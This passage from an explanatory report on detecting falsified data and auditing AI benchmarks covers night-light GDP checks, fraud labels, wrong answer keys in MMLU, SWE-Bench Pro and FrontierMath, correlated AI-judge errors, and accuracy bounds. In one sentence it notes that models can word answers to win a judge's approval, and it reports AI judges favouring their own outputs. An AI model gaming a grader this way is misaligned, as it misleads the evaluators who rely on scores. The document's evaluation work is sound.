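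The old satellites also produced blurred, uncalibrated images, according to Gibson's *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (2021), which found that a newer sensor predicts GDP 80% better across 269 European regions. Random noise in the light data flattens the slope, so it would look like falsification only if it were worse in democracies than in autocracies. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) have since corrected the light data for 1992 to 2023, and found that the corrected series better predicts local development in low-income settings, particularly over time. Rerunning Martinez's regression on it would show how much of the 35% depends on the old sensors.

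A more basic objection is that the slope differs from place to place for reasons unrelated to honesty. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that satellites now pass at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, long after most evening spending. They also describe an experiment in which researchers set up a bank of 1,000-watt lamps in dark wilderness, and the satellites detected the light on only half the nights.

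Satellites mostly detect growth that lights up new land. In US counties, Gibson and colleagues found that a 10% increase in lit area was associated with about 2.7% more GDP, compared with only 0.3% for a 10% increase in the brightness of areas already lit. Farming barely shows up, with an elasticity about a tenth of that for urban activity. In China and Indonesia, the relationship between light and GDP is steeper in metropolitan areas than outside them. The pattern is reversed in the United States, where light has been declining while the economy grows.

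Martinez's method works even if slopes vary, provided they don't vary with the type of government. The contrast between China and the United States suggests that they might. Martinez answers that differences in economic structure and level of development don't explain the result, and in the 2018 draft also ruled out urbanisation and access to electricity. Together with the evidence from the components of GDP, this makes falsification the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but the figure of 35% is less certain.

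The same research gives a stronger reason not to accuse a single country of falsifying its GDP based on its night-time lights. In Henderson and colleagues' data, light had seemed to explain 77% of the variation in GDP within countries, but that figure included variation explained by the year terms. Gibson and colleagues put the figure at 21% without the year terms.

### Weighing light against the official figure

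An evaluator may still need the best available estimate of growth for a particular country. Henderson and colleagues combine the two measurements:

estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from light

If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best weight *w* for the official figure is

w = V(light) ÷ (V(light) + V(official))

where V is the average squared error of each measurement. Suppose the prediction from light is typically wrong by 2 points. If the official figure is equally unreliable, each gets a weight of one half. If the official figure is typically wrong by only half a point, it gets 4 ÷ 4.25, or 94%.

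For countries with poor national accounts, Henderson and colleagues gave roughly equal weight to light and official figures, and their estimates differ from the official ones by up to three percentage points a year. They note that Chen and Nordhaus (2011), who used a variant of the method, gave light less weight. *Illuminating Economic Growth* (Hu and Yao, 2019) develops a related approach that lets the error in official GDP depend on how capable a country's statisticians are.

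Such errors can be large without any dishonesty. Only five countries were among Africa's ten slowest-growing economies in both the 2002 and 2006 versions of a standard dataset of national incomes.

Averaging works well for honest error but only dilutes falsification. If true growth is 3%, the office reports 6% and the light correctly indicates 3%, an equally weighted average gives 4.5%. The prediction from light can also reproduce some of the falsification, because researchers calibrate it on reported GDP. An evaluator who suspects falsification should calibrate on countries with trustworthy statistics, as Martinez did with democracies. Even then, light is far too imprecise to show whether growth reported as 5.1% was really 4.8%, and the falsified labels in the growth-target example are probably concentrated in such narrow misses.

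An outside measurement in the same units as the official one is much more convincing. Martinez cites Alberto Cavallo, who in 2013 compared official inflation in five Latin American countries with prices from the websites of large supermarkets. The two roughly agreed in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina online prices rose almost three times as fast as the official index. Because the method worked in the other four countries, it is unlikely to be the cause of the gap in Argentina.

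### Tests within the figures

When there is nothing outside to compare with, an evaluator can check whether the figures look like honest ones. The most famous test uses first digits. In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each digit *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, 30.1% of figures begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. Among 1,000 honest figures from such data, about 301 should begin with 1, though the count will usually vary between 270 and 330 by chance. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

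Benford's law applies to figures that range over several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns. Growth rates, which mostly lie between 0% and 10%, need not follow it. Nor do the invoices of a shop whose main product costs $45, so the test would flag them falsely. The test also misses an easy form of falsification, because multiplying every figure by 1.35 leaves the expected shares of leading digits unchanged.

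A second test looks for values bunched just past a threshold, like the growth figures of Chinese prefectures and the emissions readings in Gujarat. It gives a rough count of falsified values. Suppose 60 regions finished close to their targets, 50 just above and 10 just below. Without interference one would expect about 30 on each side, so about 20 of the 50 narrow successes should have been failures. But the test can't identify which 20, and it gives a false alarm if officials actually increased growth by borrowing and building, or negotiated an easier target late in the year. Evaluators can check for renegotiated targets by comparing the final targets with those announced in January.

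Another check is whether the parts add up to the reported total. For years the reported GDPs of China's provinces added up to more than the national figure, so at least one set was wrong. This needn't mean that anyone lied, since two provinces may both count the output of a company that operates in each. Inflation-adjusted components also often fail to add up for purely mathematical reasons. Figures that do add up are only weak evidence of honesty, particularly in company accounts, because any accounting software will make the books balance.

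Falsifying both trading partners' records is harder than falsifying one. Every shipment from Hong Kong to mainland China should appear as an export in Hong Kong's records and as an import in China's. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared the two in 2004 and found that the gap between reported exports and imports was largest for products with the highest taxes, where importers gained most by hiding or mislabelling goods. A gap alone would have been weak evidence of falsification, because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, goods shipped in December may arrive in January, and some goods only pass through on the way to a third country. But these differences don't explain why the gap should grow with the tax rate.

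An evaluator who finds an anomaly with one of the other tests can also check whether it is larger where somebody gains more from it, as Martinez did with elections and aid. Such a pattern would suggest falsification, because honest mistakes would rarely follow the incentives so closely.

### Company accounts and the fraud nobody caught

Researchers have trained many models to detect fraud in company accounts, usually with labels taken from enforcement cases. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, publishes releases describing the accounting cases it brings. Researchers label a company's accounts for a given year "fraud" if a release covers them and "honest" otherwise.

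The label "honest" means only that the SEC brought no case. A company that hides its fraud well is labelled honest and gains from the error, so the error counts as falsification even though nobody at the regulator has lied. All such errors make fraudulent companies look honest, and they are probably most common among the most skilful frauds.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, investors and journalists all had good reason to examine the books closely. If this scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud at those companies, comparing their rate of exposed fraud with the rate at other companies shows what share is normally detected.

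Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of fraud gets caught. From this, they estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were not already more dishonest than other companies. The true share of fraud that gets caught is higher than a third if they were, and lower if the new auditors missed some fraud.

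On these estimates, 100 of every 1,000 large companies commit fraud, but only about 33 are labeled fraudulent. The other 67 are among the 967 labeled honest in the training data. Detection depends on many things besides guilt, such as how closely journalists follow a company or which industries the regulator is investigating, so a model trained on these labels learns partly what fraud looks like and partly what gets a company caught. If fraudulent companies were caught at random, the harm would be limited, because the model could still rank companies correctly even though its probabilities would be about a third of the right size.

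Undetected frauds also distort test results. A perfect detector would flag all 100 frauds, but only 33 of them would appear in the enforcement records. A worse model that flagged only the frauds regulators tend to find would appear more precise.

When a fraud lasts several years and falls partly in the training years and partly in the test years, a model can score well by recognising the company. This problem was central to a dispute over *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, in which Yang Bao, Bin Ke and colleagues published a widely cited model in 2020. The model combined many decision trees, used raw figures from the accounts instead of financial ratios, and outperformed two earlier methods when tested on later years. Stephen Walker argued in a 2021 critique that the study's handling of multi-year frauds had inflated its results.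 Bao and colleagues defended their work, and the journal published an erratum in 2022. A safer design keeps all of a company's years in either the training set or the test set.

Language models can read the explanatory notes and management's commentary as well as the numbers, but old cases are a poor test of them, because a model that has read thousands of articles about Enron can identify the fraud without analysing Enron's accounts. Removing the company's name may not help much if the figures are distinctive enough to identify it. Testing only on accounts published after the model's training ended avoids this contamination, but investigations take years, so many of the recent frauds are still labelled "honest". Evaluators who want to avoid both contaminated old cases and unreliable new labels can pay forensic accountants to examine a random sample of recent accounts.

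### How many flagged figures are really false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when falsification is rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of falsified figures and 5% of honest ones, and an evaluator applies it to 1,000 figures of which 2% are falsified. It flags 16 of the 20 falsified figures, and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged figures, about a quarter, are really false. The same test does much better where falsification is common:

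| Share of figures falsified | Falsified and flagged | Honest but flagged | Share of flagged figures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 30%, as in the growth-target example | 240 | 35 | 87% |

At a rate of 2%, an evaluator who deleted every flagged figure would discard three honest figures for each falsified one. The honest figures would also tend to be unusual, such as those of a country that really grew very fast.

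Requiring two tests to agree helps if their false alarms are unrelated. With a second test of the same quality, about 13 of the 20 falsified figures and two or three of the honest ones would fail both, so around 84% of the flagged figures would be falsified. However, seven falsified figures would go undetected instead of four. In practice the gain is smaller, because a single cause, such as an oil discovery, can make an honest figure fail both tests.

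The middle row of the table matches Dyck and colleagues' estimate for large companies. Of the 125 companies flagged there, 80 are committing fraud, but if regulators catch a third of those 80, the enforcement records will include only about 27. An evaluator who trusted the records would conclude that 21% of the flags are correct, when the true figure is 64%.

All of these results depend on the share of falsified figures, which an evaluator can estimate only by auditing a random sample. The sample needs to be large when the share is low. If 2% of figures are falsified, an audit of 100 figures would find no falsified ones about 13% of the time.

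## Finding wrong answer keys, tests and graders

Most benchmarks take their labels from an answer key, a set of tests or a grader, any of which can be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading problems, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". Checking every item by hand is expensive for a benchmark like MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so evaluators use AI models to choose which items people should check.

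### The audit procedure

A sound audit has four steps:

1. Run several strong models on every item, and flag the items where they agree with each other but not with the key.
2. Rank the flagged items, with the most suspicious first.
3. Send them to human experts, who work out their own answers before they see the key or the models' answers.
4. Mix in a random sample of unflagged items, without telling the experts which are which.

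The first step is to look for questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the key, since models often miss a question just because it is hard. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 missed the same 160 questions, but the key was right for most of these. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

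In the third step, experts need a rule for disagreements. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark for identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Models flagged suspicious labels, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and a label changed only if two of them agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some questions probably have no single correct label.

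Auditors often skip the fourth step. Suppose the models flag 50 of 1,000 questions, and experts find that 40 of those have wrong keys. The experts also check 190 of the 950 unflagged questions and find four more wrong keys. The estimate is then

wrong keys = 40 + 950 × (4 ÷ 190) = 60

or 6% of the benchmark. Without the random sample, the auditor would report 4%, because every error that the models failed to flag would count as a correct key. Applying the rate among flagged questions to the whole benchmark would be far worse, since it would give 80%. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 90. But the estimate no longer leans in one direction.

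Experts may find fault too readily if they know that every item they review is under suspicion. The auditor can only measure this by also giving them unflagged items, which are probably fine.

### MMLU: unanimous models against the key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of MMLU on 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An earlier expert review had corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found errors in another 29 and left six unresolved, so the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases.

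The models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 63 questions. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models. One of the wrong keys was for a question about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, US net exports and US GDP both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

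Unanimous opposition from the 12 models was a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the wrong keys. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the models had unanimously opposed only 34 (40%) of the original keys. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, which would be 2.9% of the questions rather than 1.2%. The true figure may well be higher, because errors that experts have already found are probably easier to detect with models too.

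That earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), sampled questions from each subject instead of starting from disputes. It estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. That figure includes badly written questions as well as wrong keys, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.9%.

### SWE-Bench Pro: broken tests

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark in which a model adds a feature to an existing program and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, after finding problems with that older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

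An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its original code and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

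Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct programs (false negatives). Others checked too little and passed incomplete programs (false positives). The remaining faults were in the instructions, which either left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't mention checking any of the 445 unflagged tasks, so its estimate assumes they are all sound. If 5% of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37% of the benchmark. An automated filter that studies failed attempts is also likely to be better at finding strict tests than lenient ones, because a wrong solution that passes a lenient test isn't among the failures. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent review in only 4.1%.

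Some indirect evidence suggests that broken tasks inflate scores as well as lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were lenient, or by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering the original code.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Some required the model to guess the exact name that the original programmers had given to part of the code. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't include tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two results are compatible.

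OpenAI's models are judged by the benchmark it audited, and the same is true of competitors that audit benchmarks. A developer gains if auditors find fault with tasks that its models fail, and has little reason to question tasks that they pass. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's reviewers acted dishonestly, and withdrawing its own recommendation was embarrassing for the company. But choosing tasks to audit from one developer's failures can favour that developer even if every correction is right. Outside auditors can reduce this problem by reviewing failures from many developers' models and a random sample of passes.

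### FrontierMath: when the audit sample misses errors

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its history shows that reviewing a random sample isn't enough if the reviewers can't spot the errors.

Before Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark, mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviewers checked a random subsample. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that about 1 in 20 problems in the subsample needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the rate at 7% for the original release.

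Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

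Random selection keeps reviewers from looking only in the wrong places, but they can still fail to recognise an error. A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist several days, and a second reviewer who follows the first author's solution may well accept the same mistake. By 2026 models could solve many of these problems, so their answers provided a check that the earlier reviewers lacked.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models scored higher on the new version but ranked in a similar order. So the errors had much less effect on which model looked best than on conclusions about how much mathematics AI can do.

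FrontierMath's ownership also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owns 300 of the questions and has access to most of their solutions, although Epoch AI withheld 50 solutions for testing. Corrections can therefore help the company that funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that two of the hardest problems were fixed in January 2026 and that only OpenAI's models gained from the fixes. This needn't mean favouritism, since OpenAI had some of the strongest models at the time. Epoch AI also used a neutral rule for one of the fixes, rerunning every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

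### Item response theory

Requiring unanimity wastes information. If ten strong models reject a key and ten weak ones accept it, the key deserves a closer look. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes use of such patterns by estimating the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

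P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 2 and b = 0, a model one unit above average matches the key 88% of the time, and a model one unit below average does so 12% of the time.

If a is −2, these percentages swap. Negative discrimination means better models match the key less often. A wrong key would cause this, but so can an ambiguous question or a trap that catches only strong models because it relies on knowledge weaker ones lack.

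Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a variant of this idea to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Their version adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the curve:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They kept the discrimination parameter, a, positive and fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. As ability increases, the first curve rises towards 1, while the second falls from c towards 0, much as it would with a negative discrimination. They flagged a question if the falling curve fitted the models' answers better.

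The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, a total that excludes those on which models gave identical or unusable answers. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% of the keys were wrong, leaving aside questions with no clear answer. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models reject the key, reached 91.5%. Counting all models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from focusing on the strong ones. The more complex method also needs many models. Its precision among the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 71% with seven models.

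These percentages depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5.4, which compared the key with strong models' answers. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes agreed with other models' faulty reasoning. They recommend using the flags to choose which items people should review, rather than to change keys automatically.

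Their results also show the value of checking unflagged questions. About 81% of flagged questions had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. But there were far more unflagged questions, so they contained roughly 550 of these keys, compared with about 710 among the flagged questions. An auditor who checked only the flagged questions would have missed more than two-fifths of the wrong or debatable keys.

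Many of the errors came from mechanical labeling rules. In one benchmark of response quality, the answer labeled as better wrongly said that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Other errors came from older datasets copied unchecked into later benchmarks.

Item response theory can fail badly when labels are falsified, because it measures ability by agreement with those labels. In the growth-target example, the label-matching model matches the key on 90% of all questions and the reality-matching model on only 66%, so the method would rate the label-matching model as more able. The falsified questions would have positive discrimination and look like the best in the benchmark, since they are the only ones that separate the two models. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to estimate ability from questions whose labels come from another source.

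### Human graders with something to gain

People who benefit from the results can also corrupt grading. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied an example in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using Chicago public school test results from 1993 to 2000. Some teachers had an incentive to change their pupils' answers, because low scores could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year.

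Jacob and Levitt combined two indicators of cheating by teachers. The first was a class whose scores rose sharply one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. Pupils normally keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, so this pattern suggests that the earlier gain didn't come from learning. The second was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils in a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or giving the same answers to a run of questions. The repeated answers may come from a teacher in a hurry filling in the same block on several papers.

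Few honest classes should be extreme on both indicators, because the innocent explanations for each have little to do with each other. An honest class may be extreme on one because it had a bad day the following year, or on the other because its teacher drilled one topic so thoroughly that everyone answers those questions alike. If the indicators were unrelated among honest classes, only 25 in 10,000 would be in the top 5% on both. A much larger number would suggest cheating, even if nobody could tell which of those classes were honest. Jacob and Levitt used this comparison to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because a teacher who changed a few scattered answers would leave no visible pattern.

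They later tested the method by giving about 120 classes a new test under supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a year's worth of progress. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept their gains. The retest also included randomly chosen classes, which served the same purpose as the unflagged items in a benchmark audit.

Evaluators could look for similar evidence among paid annotators, who often earn more by working faster or agreeing with a preferred verdict. The equivalent of the first indicator is work that looks good until someone independent repeats it. For example, an annotator may agree with colleagues on ordinary items but do poorly on hidden items with known answers. The equivalent of the second is an improbable pattern, such as long runs of the same label or two annotators making the same unusual mistakes. If an annotator shows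 both, the evaluator should regrade a random sample of that person's work.

Some annotators may paste the questions into a chatbot. Their answers could be quite accurate, but an evaluator who hired five such people would pay for five sets of much the same answers. Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, is another way to encourage honest work.

### AI judges and their shared mistakes

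An AI judge can show *self-preference*, giving higher marks to its own answers or those of related models. Panickssery and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024, but *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested three judges on short answers in English and Kiswahili and found no meaningful preference for models from the same developer.

A simple test is to have two judges from different developers grade the same answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used a GPT judge and a Qwen judge to check whether answers contained certain critical facts. For answers from a model in the GPT judge's own family, the GPT judge found the facts 62% of the time and the Qwen judge 82%. The GPT judge was also stricter on every other model, but by a smaller margin of 12 to 18 points, which is the opposite of self-preference. Using a single judge would still have changed the scores considerably.

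Judges can also make systematic errors without favouring any developer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels for 900 answers to factual questions. Many judges marked an answer as false if it added a true detail that the short reference answer didn't contain. This kind of error could lower the ranking of a model that gives longer answers, even if it made no mistakes. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's verdicts were closer to the human labels when it was asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

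Models can also mislead a judge by wording their answers to win its approval. Evaluators often use a panel of different models as judges, hoping they will make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

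effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while we would expect independent errors to produce fewer than one such item. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

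People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected. But judges' errors also correlate on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten other judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate judges made the same errors more often. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only if the researchers ignored this overlap.

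Judges from different developers may still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Measuring the overlap in judges' errors on an audit sample makes more sense than inferring it from who developed them.

Panels work better where answers are clear-cut. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found no unanimous errors among four models on 530 mathematics problems, but six on 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of those six were grading faults, because the program rejected a correct answer in a different format. In the others, the models made the same mistake for the same reason. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram.

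### Correcting keys by consensus

Replacing a suspicious key with the answer from the models that flagged it can do a great deal of harm on a benchmark harder than MMLU. It would have worked well on MMLU itself, where the models were right in 61 of the 63 resolved disputes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the models unanimously give the right answer on 12 of those 30, roughly the rate in the MMLU audit. The outcome then depends on how often the models agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. The table compares an easy benchmark, where they do this on 0.1% of questions with correct keys, with a hard one, where they do it on 10%.

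| Benchmark | Wrong keys flagged | Correct keys flagged | Wrong keys after replacing every flagged key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 1 | 19 |
| Hard | 12 | 97 | 115 |

On the hard benchmark, "correcting" the key nearly quadruples the number of errors. The 10% is plausible. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested panels of language models on medical questions. On three common benchmarks, the panels agreed on more than half of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers contradicted the key. On a harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers contradicted it. Some of those keys may themselves be wrong, but assuming that most of them are would be reckless.

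Asking another model to check a suspect answer key isn't enough, because models trained on much of the same text can share a mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models answered differently from the key. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same alternative. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, but no clinician checked these verdicts. One disputed question asked whether a certain ovarian scan predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone test. The key was "maybe" and all 12 models answered "yes". Someone would have to read the underlying study to tell whether the models understood it better or were too confident.

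Outside evidence helps more than further opinions. When *Unanimously Wrong* presented its panels with retrieved evidence against their unanimous answers, they abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. The panels still kept most of their wrong answers after seeing the evidence, so this method is a reasonable way to rank items for human review but a poor way to settle them.

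An error that the models share is hard to remove once it is in the answer key, because their answers then match the key and the next audit won't flag it.

When labels may be falsified, using model consensus to correct them could undo an evaluator's work. Suppose an evaluator replaces the statistical office's false growth figures with accurate ones from an independent survey. Models trained on years of official announcements may all contradict the new labels, and an automatic correction based on their agreement would restore the false ones. An adjudicator should therefore change a key only on evidence that doesn't come from the models or the suspect source. The adjudicator should also be able to drop a question that has no defensible answer, and should keep the old key so that others can rescore every model under both versions.

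## Scoring models when label errors can be estimated or bounded

Evaluators can rarely correct every false label. More often, an audit or a comparison with outside data gives them a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, and perhaps in which direction. They can use this estimate to correct a model's score or put bounds on it. Some corrections work only if the model doesn't share the errors of the source of the labels, so those corrections fail for a model that imitates the source.

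### Scores in the growth-target example

In the growth-target example, the reality-matching model gives the true answer 90% of the time, and the label-matching model gives the office's answer 90% of the time.

| Questions | Number | Reality-matching: agrees with label | Reality-matching: truly right | Label-matching: agrees with label | Label-matching: truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, reported as yes | 400 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
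| Miss, reported as no | 300 | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Miss, reported as yes | 300 | 30 | 270 | 270 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 900 | 900 | 660 |

The evaluator sees only how often each model agrees with the labels, which is 66% for the reality-matching model and 90% for the label-matching one. Their true accuracies are 90% and 66%, respectively.

The label-matching model scores higher because it is wrong on the same questions as the office, not just because many labels are false. If random errors had flipped 30% of the labels instead, the reality-matching model would still score 66%, but a model with a true accuracy of 66% would score only about 56%.

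### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the evaluator knows only that at most a share *e* of the labels is wrong. Each false label can raise or lower the number of correct answers by at most one, so the true accuracy lies within *e* of the measured score *m*:

m − e ≤ true accuracy ≤ m + e

With e = 0.30, the reality-matching model's true accuracy is between 0.36 and 0.96. The label-matching model's is between 0.60 and 1.00, since accuracy can't exceed 1. The intervals overlap, so they don't show which model is more accurate.

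The econometricians Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed this kind of bound in 1995. A survey, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), explains that they distinguished contaminated data, where errors are independent of the true values, from corrupted data, where they need not be. The limits above are for corrupted data. Assuming contamination gives narrower ones:

(m − e) ÷ (1 − e) ≤ true accuracy ≤ m ÷ (1 − e)

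This would put the label-matching model between 0.86 and 1.00, but its true accuracy is 0.66. The narrower limits fail because they assume a model is as accurate on falsely labelled questions as on the others. An evaluator who suspects falsification should use the wider limits.

It can also help to ask how many false labels could overturn a ranking. Correcting one label can take a point from one model and give it to the other, which changes the gap between them by two. The label-matching model leads by 240 questions, so 120 false labels, or 12% of the total, could erase its lead. In general, this share, called the *breakdown point*, is half the lead as a share of all questions. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition and notes that later work extended the definition to any claim about the quantity of interest.

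By this standard, a benchmark with 3% of its labels wrong can guarantee the order of two models only if their scores differ by more than six points. This standard is usually too pessimistic for honest errors. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and the models still ranked in a similar order. The standard is less pessimistic when one model may have learned from the source that falsified the labels.

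Dropping the suspicious questions doesn't settle the ranking either. Suppose the evaluator sets aside 350 questions, including all 300 with false labels. Both models score 90% on the other 650, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the questions that were removed. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives Horowitz and Manski's limits for the difference between two success rates when some outcomes are unusable. Here, those limits allow a true difference of up to 35 points in either direction.

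Knowing the direction of the errors helps more. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits on a test's performance when the reference's error rates are known, without assuming that the two tests' errors are independent. The paper applies these limits to a rapid COVID-19 test that, in its authorisation study, missed 15.4% of the infections a laboratory test had found. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

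The same reasoning works for the growth-target example if the evaluator knows that the office reports every hit correctly and half of the misses as hits. Then 300 of the 700 yes labels must be false. The label-matching model disagreed with only 70 of the 700, so it must have accepted at least 230 of the false ones, and its true accuracy can be at most 74%. The lower limit is still 60%. The reality-matching model disagreed with 310 yes labels, which might include all of the false ones or none of them, so its limits remain 36% and 96%. The evaluator still can't tell which model is more accurate, but now knows that the label-matching model's 90% is too high.

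Obradović narrows the limits further by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference is wrong, the test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This is plausible for two COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same part of the nose, because both will miss an infection if that part has no virus. It is also plausible for a model trained on the office's announcements. But applying it to the reality-matching model would cap that model's estimated accuracy at 66%, when its true accuracy is 90%. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about how a particular model behaves before making this assumption.

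### Probability forecasts

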